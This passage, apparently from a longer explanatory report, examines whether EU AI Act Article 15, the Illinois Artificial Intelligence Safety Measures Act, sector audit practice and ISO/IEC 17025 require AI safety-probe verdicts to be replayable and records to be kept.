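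The European Commission's *Article 15*, which has the same start dates, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, to "perform consistently in those respects", and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A probe can keep the same accuracy on a new server while individual verdicts change, so the article doesn't clearly require the same verdict for the same input. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

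The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 1, 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), no other US law requires such audits of large AI developers.

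The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on its published framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. It must keep the audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but the act sets no such period for probe scores and doesn't require them to be replayable. A developer could commit itself to keeping replayable records by promising them in its framework, because the act requires it to follow the framework it publishes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the user in the pesticide case couldn't sue under it.

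Cooper and colleagues argue that audits in finance, healthcare and other regulated fields depend on exact replays of a model's answers, but they don't name a law that requires such replays. Industry-specific rules may require more than the EU articles and the Illinois act do.

The testing standard ISO/IEC 17025 comes closer, because it requires testing and calibration laboratories to keep enough information to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. It applies to laboratories that claim to meet the standard, not to companies that screen chat messages, and it doesn't require the repeated result to match the original bit for bit.
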